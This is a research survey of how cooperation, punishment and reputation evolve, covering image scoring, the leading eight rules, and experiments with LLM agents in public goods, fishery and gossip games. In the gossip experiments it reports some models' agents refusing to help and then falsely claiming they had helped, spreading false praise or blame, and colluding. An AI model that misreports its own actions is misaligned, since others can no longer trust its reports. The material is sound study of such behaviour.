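*Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues, 2025) tested Boyd and Richerson's strategies with language models. Eight Llama 3 70B agents dined in groups that split the bill equally, which tempts each diner to order the expensive meal. Each agent received a written strategy. "Reluctant cooperators", for example, ordered the expensive meal until someone punished them. When the prompt said that a punisher would lose 1 point and the target 3 or 6, moralists and other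 punishers replaced the reluctant cooperators. The reluctant cooperators took over when the prompt left these amounts to the model.

The researchers ran each version only once, for ten rounds. The agents followed the strategies almost perfectly, and a formula based on their scores determined which agents switched strategies. The experiment is therefore better evidence that Llama 3 can carry out a moralist's instructions than that it would choose to punish on its own.

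### Public goods and reasoning models

Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, gave language models more freedom to decide whether to punish. Seven copies of a model played a public goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, every agent chose between one group that allowed members to reward and punish one another and one that didn't, then decided how much of its 20 tokens to contribute. The experimenters multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6 and divided them equally among its members. Agents had a further 20 tokens a round to keep or spend on sanctions. In the group with sanctions, each token spent gave another agent 1 token or took away 3. If nobody used sanctions, each agent would earn 52 tokens a round if all contributed everything and 40 if all contributed nothing.

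Özgür Gürerk and colleagues ran a similar experiment with people in 2006. Many participants at first preferred the group without sanctions, but almost all had moved to the group with sanctions by the end. The table compares their behaviour with that of some of the models Piedrahita and colleagues tested between January and March 2025. For people, the share choosing sanctions comes from the final rounds.

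| Players | Average contribution (out of 20) | Chose the group with sanctions | Contributed 5 tokens or fewer | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 92.9% | Close to 0% by the end | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini (medium) | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 51.4% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% | 0.60 |

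The last three are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They contributed less than the conventional models, and o1-mini eventually stopped contributing. Its stated reason in one round was that without sanctions, "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff". People punished more often than they rewarded, while every model did the reverse.

Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning doesn't automatically lead to more cooperation, and may undermine it. The comparison is limited because all the reasoning models came from OpenAI and differed from the conventional ones in other ways too, and because the researchers could afford only one run of o1-preview. Anagnou and Salge also point out that the prompt identified the game as a public goods game, which a language model would probably recognise from its training data. A model might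 then apply the textbook analysis, in which free riding is the selfish choice. The prompt didn't include an instruction to maximise payoff, so the agents' behaviour partly reflects whatever goals the models inferred.

Punishment may destroy more than cooperation gains. In the only run with o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting, agents contributed an average of 12.6 tokens, which should have brought each of them about 47.5 tokens a round. They earned only 37, less than if nobody had contributed or punished, presumably because punishment destroyed the rest.

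### Sharing a lake

Reasoning models have done better in GovSim, a simulation of a shared natural resource that Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*. In its fishing version, five agents share a lake that can hold 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately decide how much to catch, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons, but if less than 5 tons are left, the stock collapses for good. Agents can't fine or exclude one another, so talk is their only means of enforcement.

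If each agent catches 10 tons a month, the lake refills completely every month, and each agent ends the year with 120 tons. If they empty it in the first month, each gets only 20 tons. So even a selfish agent has good reason to preserve the lake, as long as the others do too.

The original study tested 15 models on the fishing version and two mathematically equivalent ones, about sheep grazing and pollution. GPT-4o kept the resource going for all 12 months in 53 per cent of runs, Claude 3 Opus in 47 per cent and GPT-4 Turbo in 40 per cent. Most of the 15 models, including Llama 3 70B and GPT-3.5, never did.

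Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, found the same pattern of successes and failures in the fishing version. They also found that performance depended heavily on how they presented the problem. Most models, including several that had emptied the lake within two months, succeeded in an equivalent version where housemates had to clear away rubbish.

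Smaller models have since improved. Silverio and colleagues (2026) report in *Reproducibility Study* that recent small models can sustain the resource, particularly a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. In *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025) found that models trained for reasoning did better than general-purpose models of similar size. This need not contradict the public goods results, because the two games reward different things. An agent that thinks ahead can see that emptying the lake will reduce its future catches, whereas in a public goods game each contribution lowers the agent's own payoff for that round unless it influences what others do.

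Piatti and colleagues also improved results by asking agents to consider what would happen if everybody acted as they did. In the replication by Curvo and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini agents given this prompt sustained the lake's fish stock for 12 months instead of one. But the added sentence also included the amount agents could catch without depleting the stock, and Silverio and colleagues found that most of the improvement came from such numbers rather than from the moral principle.

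Piatti and colleagues tested whether groups could defend their norms by adding a newcomer to established groups of four GPT-4o agents. The newcomer hadn't seen the earlier discussions and was prompted to maximise its own profit without regard for the others. The share of runs in which the resource lasted all year fell from 53 to 33 per cent, and catches became much less equal. In one of the more successful runs, the newcomer took a large catch at first, then took less after the others objected.

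Curvo and colleagues saw the same kind of persuasion when they mixed different models. A GPT-4o-mini agent that had caught 20 tons in the first month agreed to a limit of 10 after a DeepSeek-V3 agent pointed out the danger. With four DeepSeek-V3 agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent, the lake lasted all year in every run. With three DeepSeek-V3 agents, it lasted all year in only one run out of three, and with two, it collapsed in the first month, before the agents could talk. The choice of the stronger model also mattered. With four GPT-4 Turbo agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent, the lake lasted less than four months on average.

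## Reputation as a basis for cooperation between strangers

In a large population, Ann may help Bob once and never meet him again, so he has no chance to repay her. But someone who saw or heard about what she did may later have to decide whether to help her. Biologists call this indirect reciprocity, which means helping an agent because of how it has treated others. Punishing an offender this way seems to require less sacrifice than in Axelrod's norms game, since an agent who refuses to help keeps what it would have given up by helping.

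### Image scoring

Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, simulated a donation game that repeatedly pairs a random donor with a random recipient. Every player has an *image score* that starts at 0, rises by 1 when the player helps and falls by 1 when the player refuses to help. Receiving help doesn't change it.

Each player's strategy was a number *k*, and the player helped recipients whose score was at least *k*. Scores ran from −5 to 5, so a player with *k* = −5 helped everyone and a player with *k* = 6 helped nobody. A player with *k* = 0 helped anyone whose score was not below zero, including newcomers.

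In one simulation, 100 players started with random strategies, and each act of help gave the recipient ten times what the donor lost. Each player took part in 2.5 interactions per generation on average and almost never met the same partner twice. Players left offspring in proportion to their payoffs. After 166 generations, everyone had *k* = 0, the most demanding strategy that still helps players with no record.

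Cooperation depended on donors looking at the recipient's score. When players considered only their own score, they cooperated in less than 0.1 per cent of interactions, because nobody rewarded a good score. Cooperation also depended on the share of interactions each player saw. About ten random players observed each interaction, so players in larger populations saw a smaller share. Over the long run, strategies willing to help a newcomer made up 90 per cent of a population of 20, but 47 per cent of a population of 50 and 18 per cent of a population of 100.

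### How much donors need to know

Nowak and Sigmund also analysed a simpler version, in which a player's image is good or bad depending only on their last act as a donor. Donors know a recipient's image with probability *q*. "Discriminators" refuse recipients they know to have a bad image and help everyone else.

Suppose Ann lives among discriminators and refuses to help someone. She saves *c*. Players are donors and recipients equally often, so on average she will be a recipient once before her next turn as a donor, when she can repair her image. If the donor she meets knows that she refused, she misses out on *b*. Helping therefore pays in a long game if *qb* > *c*, or

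*q* > *c*/*b*

With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, donors must know more than a third of the images. If they know half, refusing saves Ann 1 point but loses her 1.5. If they know a quarter, she loses only 0.75, so she does better to refuse. For tit-for-tat, the chance of meeting the same partner again must exceed the same threshold, *c*/*b*. Nowak and Sigmund compare their condition to Hamilton's rule, under which natural selection favours helping relatives when relatedness exceeds *c*/*b*.

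The game must also last long enough for an image to matter. Discriminators can resist defectors only if the average number of rounds exceeds (*qb* + *c*)/(*qb* − *c*). In the example, this threshold is 2 rounds if donors know every image, 5 if they know half and 11 if they know 40 per cent.

### Why it costs something to refuse a defector

Image scoring has a flaw, which appears as soon as a discriminator meets someone with a bad image:

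1. Bob refuses to help someone, so his image becomes bad.
2. Ann, a discriminator, meets Bob and refuses him. She saves 1 point, but observers record only that she refused, so her image becomes bad too.
3. Carol, another discriminator, meets Ann and refuses her. Ann misses out on 3 points, and Carol's image becomes bad.

Dave, who helps everyone, would have given up 1 point to help Bob and kept his good image. He therefore does better than Ann, even though only discriminators like Ann deter defectors. Mistakes have the same effect as Bob's refusal because they also give some players a bad image, which others then react to. Panchanathan and Boyd (2003) showed in *A tale of two defectors* that image scoring can't sustain indirect reciprocity once players make errors.

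Image scoring is fragile even without errors. When no defectors are left, discriminators and unconditional helpers behave identically and earn the same, so chance alone can increase the share of unconditional helpers. In Nowak and Sigmund's model, defectors can invade once the share of discriminators falls below *c*(2 − *w*)/(*bwq*), where *w* is the chance of another round. With *b* = 3, *c* = 1, *w* = 0.9 and every image known (*q* = 1), this threshold is 41 per cent. In their long simulations with mutation, populations cycled as discriminators replaced defectors, unconditional helpers drifted in, and defectors returned.

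### Telling justified refusals from unjustified ones

Robert Sugden had described a way around this problem in 1986. Under his idea of *standing*, players lose good standing if they refuse to help someone in good standing, but not if they refuse someone who isn't. Observers then need to know who the recipient was as well as what the donor did. Panchanathan and Boyd found that cooperation based on standing is stable even with errors.

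Standing is an assessment rule, which observers use to decide whether an agent's act earns it a good or bad reputation. The table, adapted from *Threshold behavior of a social norm in response to error proneness* (2025), shows the donor's new reputation under image scoring and three alternatives. Under all four rules, donors help good recipients and refuse bad ones.

| Assessment rule | Helps a good recipient | Refuses a good recipient | Helps a bad recipient | Refuses a bad recipient |
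|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | Good | Bad |
| Simple standing | Good | Bad | Good | Good |
| Stern judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good |
| Shunning | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad |

Under simple standing and stern judging, Ann can refuse to help Bob, who has a bad reputation, and keep her own good one. Stern judging also gives Dave a bad reputation for helping Bob, so people who help everyone can no longer free-ride on those who help only people with good reputations.

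### The leading eight

In *The leading eight*, Ohtsuki and Iwasa (2006) analysed the results of their search, published in 2004, of every rule of this general kind. The most complex rules use the donor's current reputation, the recipient's reputation, and whether the donor helped, which gives eight possible cases. A rule labels the donor good or bad in each case, so there are 2⁸ = 256 assessment rules. An action rule specifies whether a donor helps, given the two reputations, so there are 2⁴ = 16 action rules and 4,096 combinations of assessment and action rules.

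For each combination, Ohtsuki and Iwasa calculated how much a population would cooperate if everyone used it and occasionally made errors. They also checked whether a rare player with a different action rule could earn more. Only eight combinations maintained a high level of cooperation and prevented such a player from earning more. These include simple standing and stern judging, but not image scoring or shunning.

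The eight share these features:

- A donor who helps a good recipient gets a good reputation, even if the donor's reputation was bad before. This lets people make up for a mistake.
- A donor who refuses a good recipient gets a bad reputation.
- A good donor refuses a bad recipient and keeps a good reputation.

These features settle five of the eight cases. The rules differ on how to judge a good donor who helps a bad recipient, a bad donor who helps a bad recipient, and a bad donor who refuses to help one. The donor can be judged good or bad in each of these three cases, and every combination works, which gives eight rules.

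*Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) explains why the rules are stable by calculating what a good reputation is worth. Under simple standing or stern judging, it is worth exactly *b* in the long run, because a player receives help once, on average, before their next act as a donor replaces that reputation. A donor who gives up *c* to keep a good reputation therefore gains overall whenever *b* > *c*, provided that errors are very rare and everyone agrees about reputations.

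Stern judging needs a higher *b*/*c* to remain stable when errors are more frequent. If the shared record assigns the wrong reputation with probability μ, the rule is stable only when *b*/*c* > 1/(1 − 2μ). With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, it can survive as long as fewer than a third of assessments are wrong. With 5 per cent wrong, 95 per cent of players have a good reputation at any time. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) finds that all eight rules are also stable among agents that learn by trial and error, if reputations are nearly always visible and the weight agents give to the future exceeds *c*/*b*.

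Reputation can also deter second-order free riders, who leave enforcement to others. Glynatsi and colleagues let donors punish recipients with bad reputations, at a loss to themselves, as well as refuse to help them. Suppose a punishment takes 3 points from its target and 1 from the punisher, and observers think badly of anyone who merely refuses. Someone with a bad reputation then misses out on 3 points of help and loses 3 more to punishment. A donor who punishes gives up 1 point to keep a reputation worth 6, so the group doesn't need separate fines for people who fail to punish.

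### What happens when opinions differ

The search for the leading eight assumed that everyone always agrees on everyone's reputation. *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) dropped this assumption. In its simulations, each agent keeps its own list of who is good and who is bad, misses some interactions and misperceives some of those it sees.

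A single mistake can then spread. Suppose everyone in a population uses stern judging and has a good reputation. Ann helps someone, but Eve mistakenly thinks she refused, so Eve alone believes Ann is bad. Next, Carol helps Ann. The others approve because they think Ann is good, but Eve disapproves because she thinks Ann is bad. If Carol had refused, Eve would have approved and the others wouldn't. So under stern judging, two observers who disagree about the recipient will also disagree about the donor, whatever the donor does. If Eve herself refuses to help Ann, she thinks her refusal was justified, but the others think Eve is bad.

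Under simple standing, disagreements about reputation spread less easily because observers approve of anyone who helps. They still disagree about a donor who refuses to help someone whose reputation is in dispute.

Hilbe and colleagues ran simulations in which agents observed 90 per cent of other agents' interactions and misperceived 5 per cent of what they saw. Agents using stern judging ended up with random opinions of everyone, including unconditional defectors. Agents using a similar rule called judging eventually thought everyone was bad.

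In populations of 50, agents then chose between always helping, never helping and one of the eight rules. They tended to copy agents with higher payoffs, and *b* was set to five times *c*. For each of the six named rules, the table shows how common each strategy was in the long run.

| Rule available | Used the rule | Always helped | Never helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent standing | 89.1% | 0.3% | 10.6% |
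| Judging | 50.0% | 0.0% | 50.0% |
| Standing | 30.0% | 4.3% | 65.8% |
| Staying | 24.4% | 5.5% | 70.1% |
| Simple standing | 0.5% | 0.1% | 99.4% |
| Stern judging | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |

The two unnamed rules did as badly as simple standing. Under the judging rule, nobody cooperated even when half the population used it, because its users refused to cooperate with one another.

Simple standing, stern judging and the two unnamed rules all give a bad donor a good reputation for refusing to help another bad player, so defectors can improve their reputations just by meeting one another. In mixed populations, agents using these rules considered 31 to 50 per cent of defectors good. Consistent standing closes this loophole by requiring two bad players to help each other.

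But even when all agents used consistent standing and saw every interaction, they cooperated less than 70 per cent of the time once the error rate passed 5 per cent. A population using this rule can recover from one disagreement, but new errors accumulate before it does.

### Getting observers to agree again

The agents in these simulations never talk to each other. Hilbe and colleagues suggest that rules which fail under private opinions might work if people shared and discussed what they knew. In 2024, Mari Kawakatsu, Taylor Kessinger and Joshua Plotkin calculated how much gossip this would take. In their model, agents either swap opinions with random peers or consult a single source. Above a minimum amount of gossip, their opinions agree closely enough for cooperation to last. The minimum depends on the assessment rule, the error rate and the ratio of *b* to *c*. Biased gossip can help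 or harm cooperation, depending on the direction and size of the bias.

A public institution can watch some interactions and announce a single verdict on each player. Everyone shares that verdict even when it is wrong, so one error doesn't lead to more. Radzvilavicius, Kessinger and Plotkin showed in 2021 that agents can come to rely on such an institution because it benefits them, without being forced to.

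Observers can also avoid some disagreements without sharing information. In a 2019 model by Radzvilavicius, Alexander Stewart and Plotkin, "empathetic" observers judge a donor by what the donor believed about the recipient. If Eve refuses to help Ann because she thinks Ann is bad, an empathetic observer treats the refusal as justified, even if the observer thinks highly of Ann. Empathy can spread through imitation in this model. But in practice, observers would have to find out what the donor believed, and a defector could lie about it.

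Graded scores limit the damage from a single error. A player with a high score loses one point and may still count as good, rather than switching from good to bad. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Quantitative social norms favor the evolution of cooperation* describes simulations by Laura Schmid and colleagues in which such scores help cooperation survive when good-or-bad labels fail. The simulations also suggest that the best scale has more than two levels, but not very many.

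Forgiveness helps tit-for-tat recover from mistakes, but it is less useful when cooperation depends on reputation. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* (2021) tested the leading eight rules with two kinds of leniency. Occasionally giving a good reputation to someone who didn't deserve it mostly added noise and let defectors in. Occasionally helping a player with a bad reputation improved results for a few of the rules, but never led to full cooperation.

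### Experiments with people

Claus Wedekind and Manfred Milinski tested image scoring with Swiss students in 2000. Each student could repeatedly pay 1 or 2 francs to give another member of the group 4 francs. The students used pseudonyms, knew they wouldn't meet the same person with the roles reversed, and could see what the recipient had done as a donor. They often gave, and gave more to people who had been generous to others.

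This result fits both image scoring and standing, since generous players look good under either. In 2001, Milinski and colleagues tried to distinguish the two by secretly instructing one player in each group never to give. If people used standing, they wouldn't hold it against anyone who refused this player. Players did tend to hold such refusals against others, which fits image scoring better. But people can use information about a partner's previous partner if they have it. In a 2005 experiment by Gary Bolton, Elena Katok and Axel Ockenfels, participants cooperated more when they were told both what their partner had last done and how that partner's recipient had behaved before, rather than only the former. Glynatsi and colleagues describe the overall evidence on whether people excuse justified refusals as mixed.

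People may help strangers because they want to reward generosity or because they want a good reputation. Dirk Engelmann and Urs Fischbacher separated these motives in 2009 by giving only half the participants a public score at any one time. Participants without a score had nothing to gain from helping, but they still helped generous recipients more than ungenerous ones. Having a score increased helping substantially, and the researchers concluded that building a reputation mattered at least as much as rewarding generosity. Players who rewarded generosity also earned less than those who didn't, the same disadvantage that undermines discriminators in the image-scoring model.

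In 2007, Ralf Sommerfeld and colleagues studied gossip among students playing in groups of nine. Players wrote short comments about one another's behaviour, which others read before deciding whether to give. People gave more after reading praise than after reading criticism. Gossip influenced even players who could see the recipient's record, and about 44 per cent of participants changed their decisions because of it. Gossip can therefore align people's opinions, as the theory requires, but it can also lead them to ignore better evidence.

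### Cheap pseudonyms

Reputations can't deter cheating if people can discard them. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) examines this problem on the internet, where a user with a bad record can often register under a new name and look exactly like an honest newcomer.

In the simultaneous donation game with *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, if everyone trusted newcomers, a player could refuse to help in every round, collect 3 points instead of 2 and return under a new name. One solution is to make newcomers "pay their dues". A newcomer has to help established players in a round when they refuse to help back, and only then do they treat the newcomer as a member. The newcomer gets −1 in that round instead of 2. A player who cheats and returns under a new name now gains 1 point but loses 3 in the next round, so cheating isn't worthwhile if the chance of another round is above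 one third.

Honest newcomers are penalised too, because nobody can tell them apart from returning cheats. When an established player refuses a newcomer, the pair earns 2 points in total instead of 4, so points are lost overall, not just transferred to the established player. A community that people join and leave often will lose more this way than a stable one.

Friedman and Resnick proved that no equilibrium can do significantly better than this one in a large population where players meet at random, live for a limited time, can change their names and occasionally make mistakes. If players never made mistakes, a community could in principle trust all newcomers and threaten to stop cooperating if anyone cheated, but a single mistake would set off that punishment.

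Buyers on eBay seem to pay new sellers less than established ones for similar goods. In an experiment that Resnick and colleagues reported in 2006, an established seller offered matched lots of vintage postcards, some under his usual name and some under new ones. Buyers paid about 8 per cent more when he used the established name. One or two negative reviews did not measurably change what they paid under the new names, possibly because buyers already distrusted sellers with so little history.

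A community can avoid mistreating newcomers if it charges for names. In the donation game example, an entry fee of more than 1 point would outweigh what a player gains by cheating once and starting again. But a fee also keeps out honest people who expect to gain little from joining. Friedman and Resnick's other proposal is a free name that its owner can't replace. A trusted intermediary would issue each person only one name per community, using encryption so that even the intermediary couldn't tell which name belonged to whom. People could then remain anonymous but couldn't escape their record, although the intermediary would still need a way to check that nobody applied twice.

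## Reputation and gossip among AI agents

Language-model agents can read a stranger's record and write about it for others, so they could in principle maintain reputations without a programmed scoring rule. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2025) tested whether populations of these agents would learn to help strangers as successful strategies spread.

In Vallinder and Hughes's experiment, each population had 12 agents, and each agent started with 10 units of a resource. In every round, a donor chose how much to give up, and the recipient received twice that amount. The donor saw how much the recipient had given in its last turn as a donor and to whom, how much that earlier recipient had given before then, and so on for up to three rounds. So the donor could, in principle, tell whether the recipient had given little to a generous agent or to a selfish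 one. After 12 rounds, the richer half survived and passed on their strategies to six new agents. Each run lasted ten generations, and each model had five runs.

Giving rose over the generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell with GPT-4o and showed no overall trend with Gemini 1.5 Flash. The differences in wealth were very large because gifts double and recipients can pass them on. On the graphs of average final resources, the axes run to about 6,000 units for Claude, 600 for Gemini and 40 for GPT-4o.

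Claude agents gave more from the first generation, and generous Claude agents were more likely to survive. Selection increasingly favoured generosity in six generations of Claude's best run, but in only two generations of GPT-4o's best run. Results varied widely between runs for Claude and Gemini, so a single run would be a poor guide to either model. Cooperation declined in every GPT-4o run. When agents could spend resources to punish others, Claude populations cooperated even more, but GPT-4o and Gemini populations did not benefit.

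### When gossip makes helping worthwhile

Vallinder and Hughes used a fixed number of rounds, which in theory gives selfish agents no reason to help. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) therefore works out when purely selfish agents would help strangers. In its donation game, agents alternate between giving and receiving and never meet the same partner twice, which rules out direct reciprocity.

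If the last round is known, backward induction leads everyone to refuse to help, even when all actions are public. If the game is open-ended but only the two partners see what the donor did, nobody else can respond to it, so refusing is still better. Helping can be an equilibrium if the game is open-ended and news about donors reaches everyone.

Agents must also care enough about the future. Let γ, the discount factor, be the value of a point next round compared with a point now. A donor who helps now, receives help next round, and continues in this way gets

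−*c* + γ*b* − γ²*c* + γ³*b* − … = (γ*b* − *c*)/(1 − γ²)

A donor who refuses saves *c* but receives no more help, so its total payoff is 0. Helping is at least as good if γ ≥ *c*/*b*, the same threshold as for the chance of meeting again under tit-for-tat.

Gossip can replace direct observation if recipients report donors' behaviour truthfully. A recipient in this game won't meet the donor again, so it gains nothing by either lying or telling the truth. The cooperative equilibrium therefore depends on agents being truthful when they have no stake in it. There is also an equilibrium in which every agent refuses to donate.

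The strategy in the proof has the same flaw as image scoring, because an agent that refuses to cooperate with a known defector gets a bad report itself. Simple standing would avoid this without raising the threshold for γ.

### Cooperation with and without gossip

Zhu and colleagues then tested eight models from 2024 and 2025 in a system they call ALIGN. Each population consisted of nine copies of one model, with *b* = 5 and *c* = 1. After each decision, the recipient chose one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism, and wrote a short message about the donor that all agents could read from then on. The researchers prompted the agents to maximise their own long-term payoff, without telling them to cooperate or track reputations.

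The table shows how often donors helped. Every game lasted 36 rounds, but the prompt said that it would continue indefinitely, except in the "known end" column. In the last two columns, recipients could send only a 0 or a 1 instead of a message.

| Model | No gossip | Gossip | Gossip, known end | 0 or 1, meaning unexplained | 0 or 1, meaning explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% | 96% | 99% | 100% |
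| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 54% | 10% | 81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 0% | 26% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 0% | 94% | 0% | 87% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 0% | 100% | 0% | 82% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 2% | 20% | 99% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 73% | 0% | 3% | 56% |
| Qwen3 235B | 0% | 69% | 0% | 19% | 36% |

Gossip increased cooperation for all eight models in the open-ended game. When the game had a known end, six of them almost never helped others, as theory predicts for selfish agents.

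Reviews had a similar effect in a simulated market with six buyers and six sellers, where sellers could save money by supplying low-quality goods. With DeepSeek's reasoning mode, sellers chose high quality 11 per cent of the time without reviews and 99 per cent with them. With GPT-4o Mini, reviews raised the share only from 0 to 13 per cent.

### Do reasoning models cooperate less?

In Piedrahita and colleagues' public goods games, reasoning models contributed less than conventional ones. Zhu and colleagues argue that reasoning models respond more closely to incentives, rather than being inherently less cooperative. To test this, they lowered γ to 0.1, below the game's threshold of 0.2. DeepSeek's reasoning mode then never helped and o4-mini helped 1 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o Mini always helped. When γ was 0.5, DeepSeek's reasoning mode helped 80 per cent of the time and o4-mini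 97 per cent.

These results fit the argument, but reasoning may explain only part of the difference. DeepSeek's chat and reasoning modes behaved almost identically with gossip, without gossip, and when the end was known. They differed when γ was 0.1, and the chat mode still helped 27 per cent of the time in that case.

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, also found little difference between models that reason at length before answering and models that don't in social dilemmas played only once. Recent models nearly always defected, including two that didn't reason at length. Only the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers now train all their models on written reasoning, even those that don't reason at length when used.

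### Lies and unexplained signals

A signal needs a shared meaning before it can support a reputation. When recipients could send only a 0 or a 1, with no explanation of which was good, o4-mini's cooperation fell from 98 to 20 per cent. In explaining one refusal, o4-mini wrote that signals without an agreed meaning couldn't earn it future help. Its agents had to agree on an arbitrary convention as well as resist the temptation to defect.

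Once the prompt explained the signals, o4-mini helped 99 per cent of the time. Four other models still helped less than they had with full messages, but each condition had only five runs, and the gaps are small enough to be chance. Written gossip may therefore work better largely because the models can already interpret praise and criticism. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have learned human assumptions about reputation from their training data, so the experiment doesn't show agents inventing a reputation system from nothing.

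Some of the gossip was false. A Gemini agent praised a donor for cooperating when the donor had just refused to help, and a Qwen3 agent condemned a donor that had helped. Zhu and colleagues also added two colluding agents that always refused to help, praised each other and falsely accused everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the colluders. The ordinary agents could compare gossip with their own experience, and they helped the colluders less as evidence against them accumulated.

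Some models cooperated much less when donors could also report on themselves. Cooperation fell from 94 to 15 per cent for Llama 4 Maverick, from 73 to 22 per cent for Kimi K2 and from 69 per cent to zero for Qwen3. Agents using these three models often refused to help and then claimed that they had helped. DeepSeek's reasoning mode and o4-mini still cooperated at least 94 per cent of the time and were nearly always honest. ALIGN was therefore robust for only some of the models, although Zhu and colleagues present the test as evidence that it is robust.

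### Cutting ties with bad partners

In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, Ren, Fu and colleagues (2026) let agents choose whom to stay in contact with, whereas agents in ALIGN must interact with whoever they meet. Their system, RepuNet, had 20 agents running GPT-4o Mini. After each encounter, an agent described its partner's reputation in words, scored it from −1 to 1 and decided whether to keep the connection. It could also gossip about the partner to others, who might then end their own connections with that partner.

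Cutting ties with defectors can help cooperators meet one another more often, so that more of the benefits they create go to other cooperators. It also lets an agent avoid a known defector without defecting against it and possibly damaging its own reputation.

Ren and colleagues tested the system in a prisoner's dilemma, a voluntary energy-saving programme and an investment game. The table shows the cooperation rate at the end of each.

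| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| No gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip, but no reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

With the full system, cooperators formed dense clusters and defectors became isolated. But Ren and colleagues didn't test reputations without the ability to cut ties, so the results don't show how much that ability contributed. They also gave some agents prosocial preferences from the start, so others had cooperators to cluster around.

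Gossip added little in all three games. In the energy-saving game, about 90 per cent of it was positive. This may partly explain why it added little, since praise for good partners doesn't directly warn anyone about bad ones.

### Which assessment rules models apply

An agent that gossips also needs an assessment rule to decide what deserves praise. Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, extracted these rules from 21 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Each of 43,200 prompts described a donor who had helped or refused to help a recipient with a stated reputation, good or bad, and asked the model to judge the donor as good or bad. A model's rule was the share of "good" answers it gave for each of the four combinations of donor action and recipient reputation.

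Every model except Llama 2 7B generally approved of helping a recipient with a good reputation and disapproved of refusing one. Most also approved of helping a recipient with a bad reputation, but they differed on whether refusing one was acceptable, which put their rules somewhere between image scoring and simple standing. Newer and larger models tended to be closer to simple standing. Llama 3.3 70B was the only one close to stern judging, which disapproves of helping someone with a bad reputation. In nearly all the models, judgements also varied with the gender and cultural background that people's names suggested, and even more with the situation described.

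Pires and colleagues put these rules into an evolutionary model of 100 people, who could always help, never help, or help only those with a good reputation. Everyone adopted a language model's verdicts. When *b* was five times *c*, errors were occasional and everyone agreed on reputations, people helped about 96 per cent of the time under stern judging, 75 per cent under simple standing, 51 per cent under image scoring and 24 per cent under shunning.

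When people formed separate opinions, Llama 3.3 70B's rule led to almost no cooperation, as stern judging did in simulations by Hilbe and colleagues. Claude 3.5 Haiku's rule, which was close to image scoring, kept cooperation at a moderate level whether or not opinions were shared. A rule that works for agents with a common database may therefore fail among agents that keep their own records.

GPT-4o's rule was close to simple standing but produced little cooperation, because it sometimes rated people as good after they refused to help good recipients. When Pires and colleagues told four models that their goal was to maximise cooperation, all four moved towards image scoring, which helps when opinions are private but is far from the best rule when they are shared.

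The study tests models' judgments of written examples and what would happen if people followed those judgments completely. It doesn't test whether the models use the same rules when their own payoffs are at stake.

### Learning that reputation matters

Reinforcement-learning agents start without the knowledge of praise and blame that language models have, and they struggle to learn the value of a good reputation. If Ann helps Bob, her reward may come much later, from someone who heard about her help through others. Standard methods learn by trial and error which actions lead to rewards, and they easily miss this link because so much else happens in between.

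*The Reciprocity Gradient* describes a method that calculates the link instead. The learner watches how others act and gossip, and builds its own model of each of them. It then uses these models to estimate how a small change in its behaviour would affect its reputation, how that would affect what others do, and how much reward would come back. In a simplified case with one later encounter, the gain from giving slightly more help is

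−*c* + *b* × (improvement in reputation per unit of help) × (help received per unit of reputation)

Suppose that *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, each unit of help Ann gives improves her reputation by 0.8 units, and each unit of reputation brings her half a unit of help. Giving one more unit of help then earns her a net 3 × 0.8 × 0.5 − 1 = 0.2 points. The full method adds up these effects over every chain of agents through which a reputation can spread.

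In the main experiment, one learner played with an agent that always defected and another that cooperated more when both its own reputation and its partner's were good, so the learner had to earn a good reputation and speak well of the cooperative agent. It reached about 99 per cent of the payoff from full cooperation, with no extra reward for good behaviour. Four other learning methods, including one that adjusts rewards according to reputation, settled on the same action whatever the partner's reputation. When each pair could meet only once per game, the new method's score fell to 79 per cent, and the learner's gossip no longer depended on what the donor had done.

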